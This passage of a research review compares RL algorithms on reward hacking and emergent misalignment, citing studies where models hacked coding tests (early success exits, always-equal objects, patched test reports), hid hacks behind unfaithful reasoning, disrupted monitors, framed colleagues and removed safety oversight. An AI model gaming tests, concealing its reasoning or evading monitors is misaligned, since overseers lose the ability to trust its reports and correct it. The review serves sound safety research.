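### Two rewards added together

Another study measured hacking at the end of training, by which time each algorithm had largely settled on one behaviour. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for a negative answer, to imitate a flaw in a grader. Only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative. The researchers compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation, and MO-GRPO, which standardizes each reward separately before adding them. The results, in percent,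 were:

| Training | Negative answers, 1.7B model | Solved in four attempts, 1.7B model | Negative answers, 4B model | Solved in four attempts, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 7.6 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 3.6 | 48.1 | 3.9 | 63.4 |
| GRPO, both rewards | 99.9 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 4.1 |
| Dr. GRPO, both rewards | 100.0 | 3.6 | 100.0 | 3.9 |
| MO-GRPO, both rewards | 99.9 | 3.3 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
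| GRPO, second reward only for correct answers | 3.3 | 49.4 | 4.1 | 63.2 |

Changing how the rewards were combined solved the problem, while changing how the algorithm computed advantages made almost no difference. The results were similar when the second reward was for answers shorter than 200 tokens. At 4 billion parameters, all three algorithms ended with answers averaging nine tokens, usually just a guess. In programming, a reward for very fast programs produced programs that exited immediately without solving anything.

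A small model in the paper shows why. In one example, an honest attempt earns an average of 1.01 points from the two rewards and the shortcut earns 1.10, because the shortcut always earns the second reward while honest attempts sometimes fail. The policy initially makes an honest attempt 45 percent of the time and takes the shortcut 5 percent of the time. GRPO, Dr. GRPO and an exact policy gradient all make honest attempts more common at first, then switch almost entirely to the shortcut. A comparison after equal steps could therefore measure one algorithm before the switch and another after it.

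The study also gives a reason to doubt that GRPO's division by the standard deviation generally protects against hacking. When Li and colleagues gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and negative answers only 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model still did not hack the reward, but the smaller one gave negative answers 99.9 percent of the time. On a hard problem, all eight answers may be wrong and only one negative. If the negative answer receives 0.1 and the others receive nothing, GRPO's division gives the negative answer an advantage of 2.65, the same as for a reward of 1 or 100. Subtracting the mean alone would give it an advantage of only 0.09.

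The division that shrinks the 5-point reward for refusing also magnifies a tiny reward for a shortcut. GRPO may therefore be less prone to reward hacking than RLOO when the hack earns an unusually large reward, and more prone when it earns a small one. Running Dr. GRPO with the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights would test this directly.

### Racial bias in Llama 3

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested models for bias against African Americans, which is closer to a disposition. They first trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, using RLOO, DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which like DPO learns directly from recorded comparisons.

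In the test for covert bias, each model received text in African American English and in Standard American English, and completed a sentence about the speaker. The test compared the probability the model gave each personality trait after the two kinds of text. In one version, the texts had the same meaning, so a difference reflected the dialect. A separate test for overt bias named the racial groups.

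Before training, Llama 3 associated African American English with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. This pattern persisted under all three methods, although ORPO changed it somewhat more than the others did. Overt bias changed more easily than this pattern.

This is weak evidence that the choice of algorithm doesn't matter for dispositions. RLOO was the only reinforcement-learning algorithm in the study, and its reward came from a separate model trained on other data, so its training signal differed from that of the other methods. The training data also contained little that would change how the models judged a dialect. Barnhart and colleagues also used different data to train models with DPO on answers translated into African American English, and the overall pattern again persisted. The results show that this bias is hard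 to remove by training on general preferences, but they do not show how PPO, GRPO and RLOO would compare if the reward targeted the bias directly.

### Which models and algorithms are missing?

| Study | Reinforcement-learning algorithms | Largest model in the main comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax, REINFORCE++ | 7 billion | Accuracy after equal steps |
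| Li | GRPO, GSPO, CISPO | 1.5 billion | Final accuracy |
| Chauhan and colleagues | PPO, GRPO | 14 billion | Final accuracy |
| Yao and colleagues | GRPO, RLOO, DAPO | 8 billion | Speed and hacking |
| Li, Woo and colleagues | GRPO, Dr. GRPO, MO-GRPO | 4 billion | Final accuracy and hacking |
| Barnhart and colleagues | RLOO | 8 billion | Racial bias |

The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. Size could matter a great deal, since DAPO's hacking rate fell by more than 20 points between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The two hacking studies also rewarded simple, artificial shortcuts, and neither tested whether the models began to misbehave in other ways (emergent misalignment).

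Neither hacking study included PPO or any other algorithm with a value model, so their results are weak evidence about PPO. A value model could learn to predict the reward for a refusal from its first few words and help the policy find the phrase sooner, but a poorly trained one could slow the policy's learning. An experiment with PPO would need to compare models at equal reward to tell slower learning from real resistance to hacking.

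## Do safety findings from one training regime hold in another?

Most studies of misbehaviour after reinforcement learning cover one training regime, meaning one combination of algorithm, reward, KL penalty, starting model and data. Another regime may produce the same kind of misbehaviour at a different rate. For example, models might learn to cheat on tests in both regimes, but do so in 5 percent of answers in one and 60 percent in the other. Several kinds of misbehaviour have appeared in more than one regime, but their rates have varied widely, even between runs of the same algorithm.

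### Findings from the PPO period

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when a policy is pushed too far against an imperfect reward model. A large reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimized answers against the smaller models, either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

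$$\text{best-of-n:}\quad d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{PPO:}\quad d\,(a - b \log d)$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. Over-optimization appeared under both methods, but along different curves. DeepSeek saw the same kind of failure under GRPO, in the run where the helpfulness reward rose while programming performance fell. It did not fit a curve, so its run does not show how far a GRPO policy can move before quality drops.

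The result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) depends less on the algorithm, because it concerns the policies that a KL-penalized objective allows. If errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Replacing PPO with GRPO would not remove those policies, though it might change how quickly training reaches one.

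For sycophancy, the main evidence points to the preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from several developers, and found that people and preference models sometimes favour an answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. The study did not compare algorithms, but a reward with this bias encourages flattery whichever algorithm maximizes it. The two recent comparisons of reward hacking under group-based algorithms did not measure sycophancy, and OpenAI did not name the algorithm behind its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

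In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with PPO on reading questions and programming problems. People then had a few minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models no better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Repeating the experiment with GRPO would require human judges and a reward based on human approval, because a reward based on known answers would give no credit for persuasion. The newer studies of group-based training mostly use automatic tests and model judges, so they don't show whether GRPO or DAPO would also teach a model to mislead people.

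### Reproducing Anthropic's result with DAPO

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack their rewards in its production training environments also showed emergent misalignment, behaving badly on unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to reproduce the result with open models. The team did not know the details of Anthropic's post-training and had no access to Claude's weights.

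AISI used DAPO to train Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The models trained on hard competitive-programming problems that AISI had made vulnerable to three hacks, which Anthropic had also used. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer, or add a file that changes the test report to "passed". The reward for passing the tests was four times the reward for using the required reasoning format.

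In one version, AISI described the hacks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. In the other version, the prompt did not mention the hacks, but the models had first been trained on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, blog posts and research papers that described them. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did, although AISI had raised DAPO's upper clipping limit and sampled larger groups to encourage exploration. AISI also accidentally ran a version with both the documents and the prompt, in which all four models learned to hack.

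Misalignment was much less consistent. The table shows some of the most affected models, with the percentage of misaligned answers on each of four tests and AISI's aggregate score. The first two tests consist of general questions, including some about the model's own values. The other two give the model an opportunity to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague.

| Model | Source of the hacks | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitor disruption | Frame colleague | Aggregate |
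|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1 | 3.0 | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3 | 1.0 | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2 | 3.0 | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | Both | 4.4 | 10.5 | 3 | 71 | 14.8 |

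The test about framing a colleague contributes 65 of the 77 points behind Olmo's aggregate score of 12.8. Without it, the model would look only slightly misaligned. GPT-OSS 20B's highest score was on the test about disrupting the monitor.

The aggregates also depend on how AISI averaged the tests. Each aggregate is the sum of the four scores divided by six. AISI started with Anthropic's six tests and says it removed two that did not work well for open models, so the removed tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise 12.8 percent to about 19 percent. AISI also replaced Anthropic's graders, which had marked some confused or evasive answers as misaligned, with a stricter judge. Its rates are therefore not directly comparable with Anthropic's, regardless of the training algorithms.

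AISI repeated the training with the hacks disabled to separate the effect of hacking from that of ordinary training. Compared with this baseline, Olmo 32B's aggregate misalignment rose significantly after training on the documents. The increase for Olmo 7B was less clear because its baseline had also drifted slightly towards misalignment. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, became significantly less misaligned in the version with both the documents and the prompt.

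Some of the misalignment may have come from the documents, which raised the aggregate misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B even before reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this effect in its own model. DAPO cannot explain the difference, because AISI had not yet used it when the scores rose.

### A penalty that hides the hack

AISI also found that the KL penalty affected the models' written reasoning. Without the penalty, Olmo 32B usually said in its reasoning that it would use a hack. With $\beta$ at 0.02, it still learned to hack, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. This mismatch, which AISI calls unfaithful reasoning, matters for safety because developers may rely on a model's reasoning to catch misconduct.

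The first comparison had only one run with each setting. In June 2026, UK AISI published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, which repeated the comparison with three random seeds for Olmo 32B. Reasoning was consistently less faithful with the penalty. In one pair of runs with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70 percent of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly all with it. The penalty increases unfaithful reasoning in both models, but the rate without it depends strongly on the model.

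AISI's preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses reasoning that describes the hack, because the reference model would rarely write it. Suppose the reference model announces a hack in 1 of 10,000 answers, and half of those answers go on to hack. Suppose also that after honest reasoning it hacks once in 1,000 answers. A policy that always hacks pays a penalty proportional to the logarithm of how rare its behaviour was in the reference model:

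| What the policy always does | Cost of the reasoning | Cost of the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the hack, then hacks | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.9 |
| Describes an honest attempt, then hacks | almost 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Both policies pass the tests and earn the same reward, so a penalty on the whole answer favours the second. Penalising only the code favours the first, because the reference model gives a hack a higher probability after reasoning that announces it. When AISI made this change, the rate of unfaithful reasoning roughly halved. The numbers in the table are invented, and if the reference model almost never hacked without disclosing it in its reasoning, a penalty on the whole answer would also favour the first policy.

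The explanation holds only if the model can hack without first reasoning about it. One reader removed all the reasoning from answers by a checkpoint AISI released, and the checkpoint still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. AISI also tested three commercial models on environments with known weaknesses, and they could almost always find the exploit without reasoning. With more complicated hacks, a model might have to work out the exploit in writing, and the reward would then reinforce reasoning that describes it.

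AISI could also make the reasoning faithful by subtracting half a point when a judge found a mismatch, compared with 4 points for a successful hack. The team warns that a model might learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more honest.

Models that hacked openly had about three times the misalignment rate of models that hid the hack, both without the KL penalty and with the penalty plus a reward for faithful reasoning. The second case suggests that the penalty alone does not prevent misalignment from spreading. However, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that adding a KL loss in supervised fine-tuning let a model learn a narrow bad behaviour without becoming broadly misaligned. The pattern was not uniform even within AISI's work. In the earlier prompted runs, Olmo 7B's aggregate score was 4.0 percent without the penalty and 4.3 percent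 with it.

Other pressures on reasoning can have the opposite effect. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL* reports that GRPO training on mathematics with a penalty for long answers made reasoning more faithful on a test where the prompt contains a hint to the answer. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the test checks whether the reasoning mentions a hint the model used, while AISI checked whether the reasoning matched a hack in the code.

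The same value of $\beta$ can also have different effects in different programs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that incorrect gradients for the KL penalty have spread to widely used training libraries, including TRL, which AISI used to build its code. AISI's result applies to the penalty as its program implemented it, and a corrected penalty with $\beta$ at 0.02 might hide more or fewer hacks.

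AISI added the KL penalty for these experiments; DAPO normally lacks one. Researchers using DAPO's default settings could see the model hack openly in readable reasoning and conclude that monitoring the reasoning works well. That conclusion might not hold for DAPO with a KL penalty, though it might for GRPO without one.

### Hacking without broad misalignment

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a wider range of coding environments. They didn't tell the models about the hacks, in prompts or in documents, and used no KL penalty. Both models discovered hacks during training. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so.

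The hacking carried over to some environments outside the training set but not others. It appeared in one where the model could cheat against a chess program. The models often tried the first exploit they thought of and then gave up, even when another was available. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to seek reward.

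Both models scored close to zero on the tests for broader misalignment, including the six from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, which it had also done before training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to make misalignment more likely by telling the model during training that hacking was evil and forbidden. The hacking rate dropped for a while and then recovered, but the misalignment scores hardly changed.

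The two studies agree fairly well on the one model they share, even though Yudelson and Ivanov appear not to have reproduced AISI's result. GPT-OSS 120B showed only a minimal increase in misalignment in AISI's prompted runs. AISI's high scores came from the Olmo models, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train.

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour did produce emergent misalignment in both of the models Yudelson and Ivanov used, so the models are not immune to it. The researchers suggest that training on documents about reward hacking may have taught AISI's and Anthropic's models to treat hacking as one recognizable trait, perhaps associated with a malicious character. But they point out that misalignment also appeared in versions not trained on the documents. They also list their own algorithm, settings and length of training as possible causes of the difference in results.

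Published results may also overstate how common emergent misalignment is. One reader recalled in a comment that several private attempts to produce it by teaching reward hacking with reinforcement learning had failed and remained unpublished. If this recollection is right, the published studies are a better guide to whether emergent misalignment can occur than to how often it does. Another comment on Yudelson and Ivanov's post quotes an OpenAI report that found no sign of a malicious persona in a model's reasoning, even when the model took misaligned actions.

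### OpenAI's two kinds of bad reward

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used reinforcement learning to train the reasoning model o3-mini. The grader rewarded wrong answers in one of four areas: code security, health, law or car maintenance. Training in many of these areas made the models misaligned on unrelated questions. Some models adopted a different persona in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy".

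The team also tested a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tasks because its grader missed changes to the tests. By the end of training it cheated about 80 percent of the time, while the same model trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Both versions scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test.

More specific tests did find a difference. The hacking model more often pretended to have used tools it couldn't access and more often removed safety oversight that got in the way of its task. Both tendencies rose during its training and fell during the other model's. The hacking model did not invent more facts about events after its training data ended. The team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of hacking, without reinforcement learning. It too scored 0 percent on the main test but did worse on all three specific tests.

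Whether reward hacking leads to misalignment therefore depends partly on what counts as misalignment. The main test asks 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and counts only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned. On similar general questions, AISI's models in the table scored 1.2 to 4.4 percent, and Yudelson and Ivanov's scored around 1 percent. In all three studies, models that learned to hack code rarely gave openly malicious answers to general questions. The results differ more for situations where the model can sabotage something or deceive someone.

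### The starting model

Wang and colleagues repeated the wrong-answer experiments on a "helpful-only" version of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained without safety data. After reinforcement learning, this version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. In similar experiments with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o, safety training made little difference. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the policy learns from its own answers.

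*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) supports this with experiments using GRPO. In one environment, base models from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, with about 7 billion parameters each, learned to exploit users in harmful ways. The safety-trained chat versions, given the same RL training, did so little or not at all. However, whether safety training reduced or increased harmful behavior depended on the design of the environment.

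Where safety training protects a model, it should also do so under PPO, because all these algorithms can reinforce only answers that the policy samples. Researchers who switch from PPO to GRPO and also from a base model to a chat model could easily mistake this protection for an effect of GRPO.

### What changed between the studies

The four studies of reward hacking in code differ in nearly every part of the training regime:

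| | Anthropic | AISI | Yudelson and Ivanov | OpenAI's hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Claude | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | o3-mini family |
| Algorithm | Unknown to AISI | DAPO | Not named | Not named |
| KL penalty | Unknown to AISI | None to 0.1 | None | Not stated |
| Source of the hacks | Prompt or documents | Prompt, documents or both | Found in training | Found in training |
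| Environments | Production coding tasks | Programming problems with three hacks | Varied, mostly software engineering | Programming tasks with a weak grader |
| Judge | Partly specific to Claude | Strict, Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Strict, GPT-4o |

If AISI's models were less misaligned than Anthropic's, DAPO could be the reason, but so could any other difference listed in the table. AISI suggests that more misalignment might come from larger models, more varied hacks, or training that gives the assistant a stronger character, none of which is a change of algorithm.

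In AISI's own runs, rates varied even when the algorithm stayed the same. With no KL penalty, Olmo 32B's aggregate rate ranged from 4.9 to 8.6 percent depending on how the prompt described the hacks. Adding a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ to the run that had scored 8.6 percent, with the same wording, lowered the rate to 4.4 percent.

Random seeds made an even larger difference. Two runs of Olmo 7B, trained on the documents with the same settings, framed a colleague 65 and 39 percent of the time. The scores for this test are all whole percentages, which is consistent with about 100 samples per model. If so, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, and sampling alone is unlikely to explain the 26-point gap.

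Two runs give only a rough idea of the variation, but they imply a standard deviation of about 18 points between seeds. To detect a 10-point difference between two algorithms at twice its standard error, a researcher would then need

$$n = 2\left(\frac{18.4}{5}\right)^2 \approx 27$$

runs of each. Comparing one PPO run with one DAPO run would reveal almost nothing about rates. It could show that a behaviour is possible under both algorithms, since a single clear case is enough for that. AISI has released its environments, documents and settings, so other researchers could replace DAPO with PPO or GRPO and keep the rest of the regime fixed.

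### A finding repeated under PPO, GRPO and DPO

One alignment result has been tested this way, though mostly in a toy setting. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one and then train the small model on preferences. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) argues for training the large model on preferences first and then distilling it. Distillation tends to remove rare behaviours, so if a desirable behaviour is rare, the small model seldom samples it. A KL penalty anchored to the small model then discourages the policy from recovering that behaviour.

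In the toy experiment, each model is a mixture of clusters of points on a plane. The true distribution has eight clusters, the larger model six, and the distilled model three or four. The reward is highest at the centre of one cluster. Cha and Cho tried aligning the model before and after distilling it, using PPO, GRPO and DPO and varying the KL coefficient and the number of iterations over 20 random seeds. Under all three algorithms, aligning first led to higher reward and more consistent results.

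They then tested PPO and DPO, but not GRPO, on SmolLM2 language models with 360 and 135 million parameters. The main finding held with both algorithms, as aligning first again gave higher reward and matched the target behaviour better. A secondary effect depended on the algorithm, with distilling first preserving slightly more of the original model's range under DPO but less under PPO.

All three algorithms used the same kind of penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model, which makes their agreement less surprising. If the reference model gives a desirable answer once in a million attempts and the policy gives it half the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 13.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, one of the values in the toy experiment, the penalty on that answer is 6.6 points, compared with a maximum reward of 10. With R1-Zero's $\beta$ of 0.001 it would be 0.013, and with DAPO's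 default settings it would be zero. The small model would still rarely sample the answer, but the penalty would no longer discourage it. A developer who switched from PPO with a strong penalty to DAPO without one might find that the order of training mattered less, and could wrongly credit the new algorithm.
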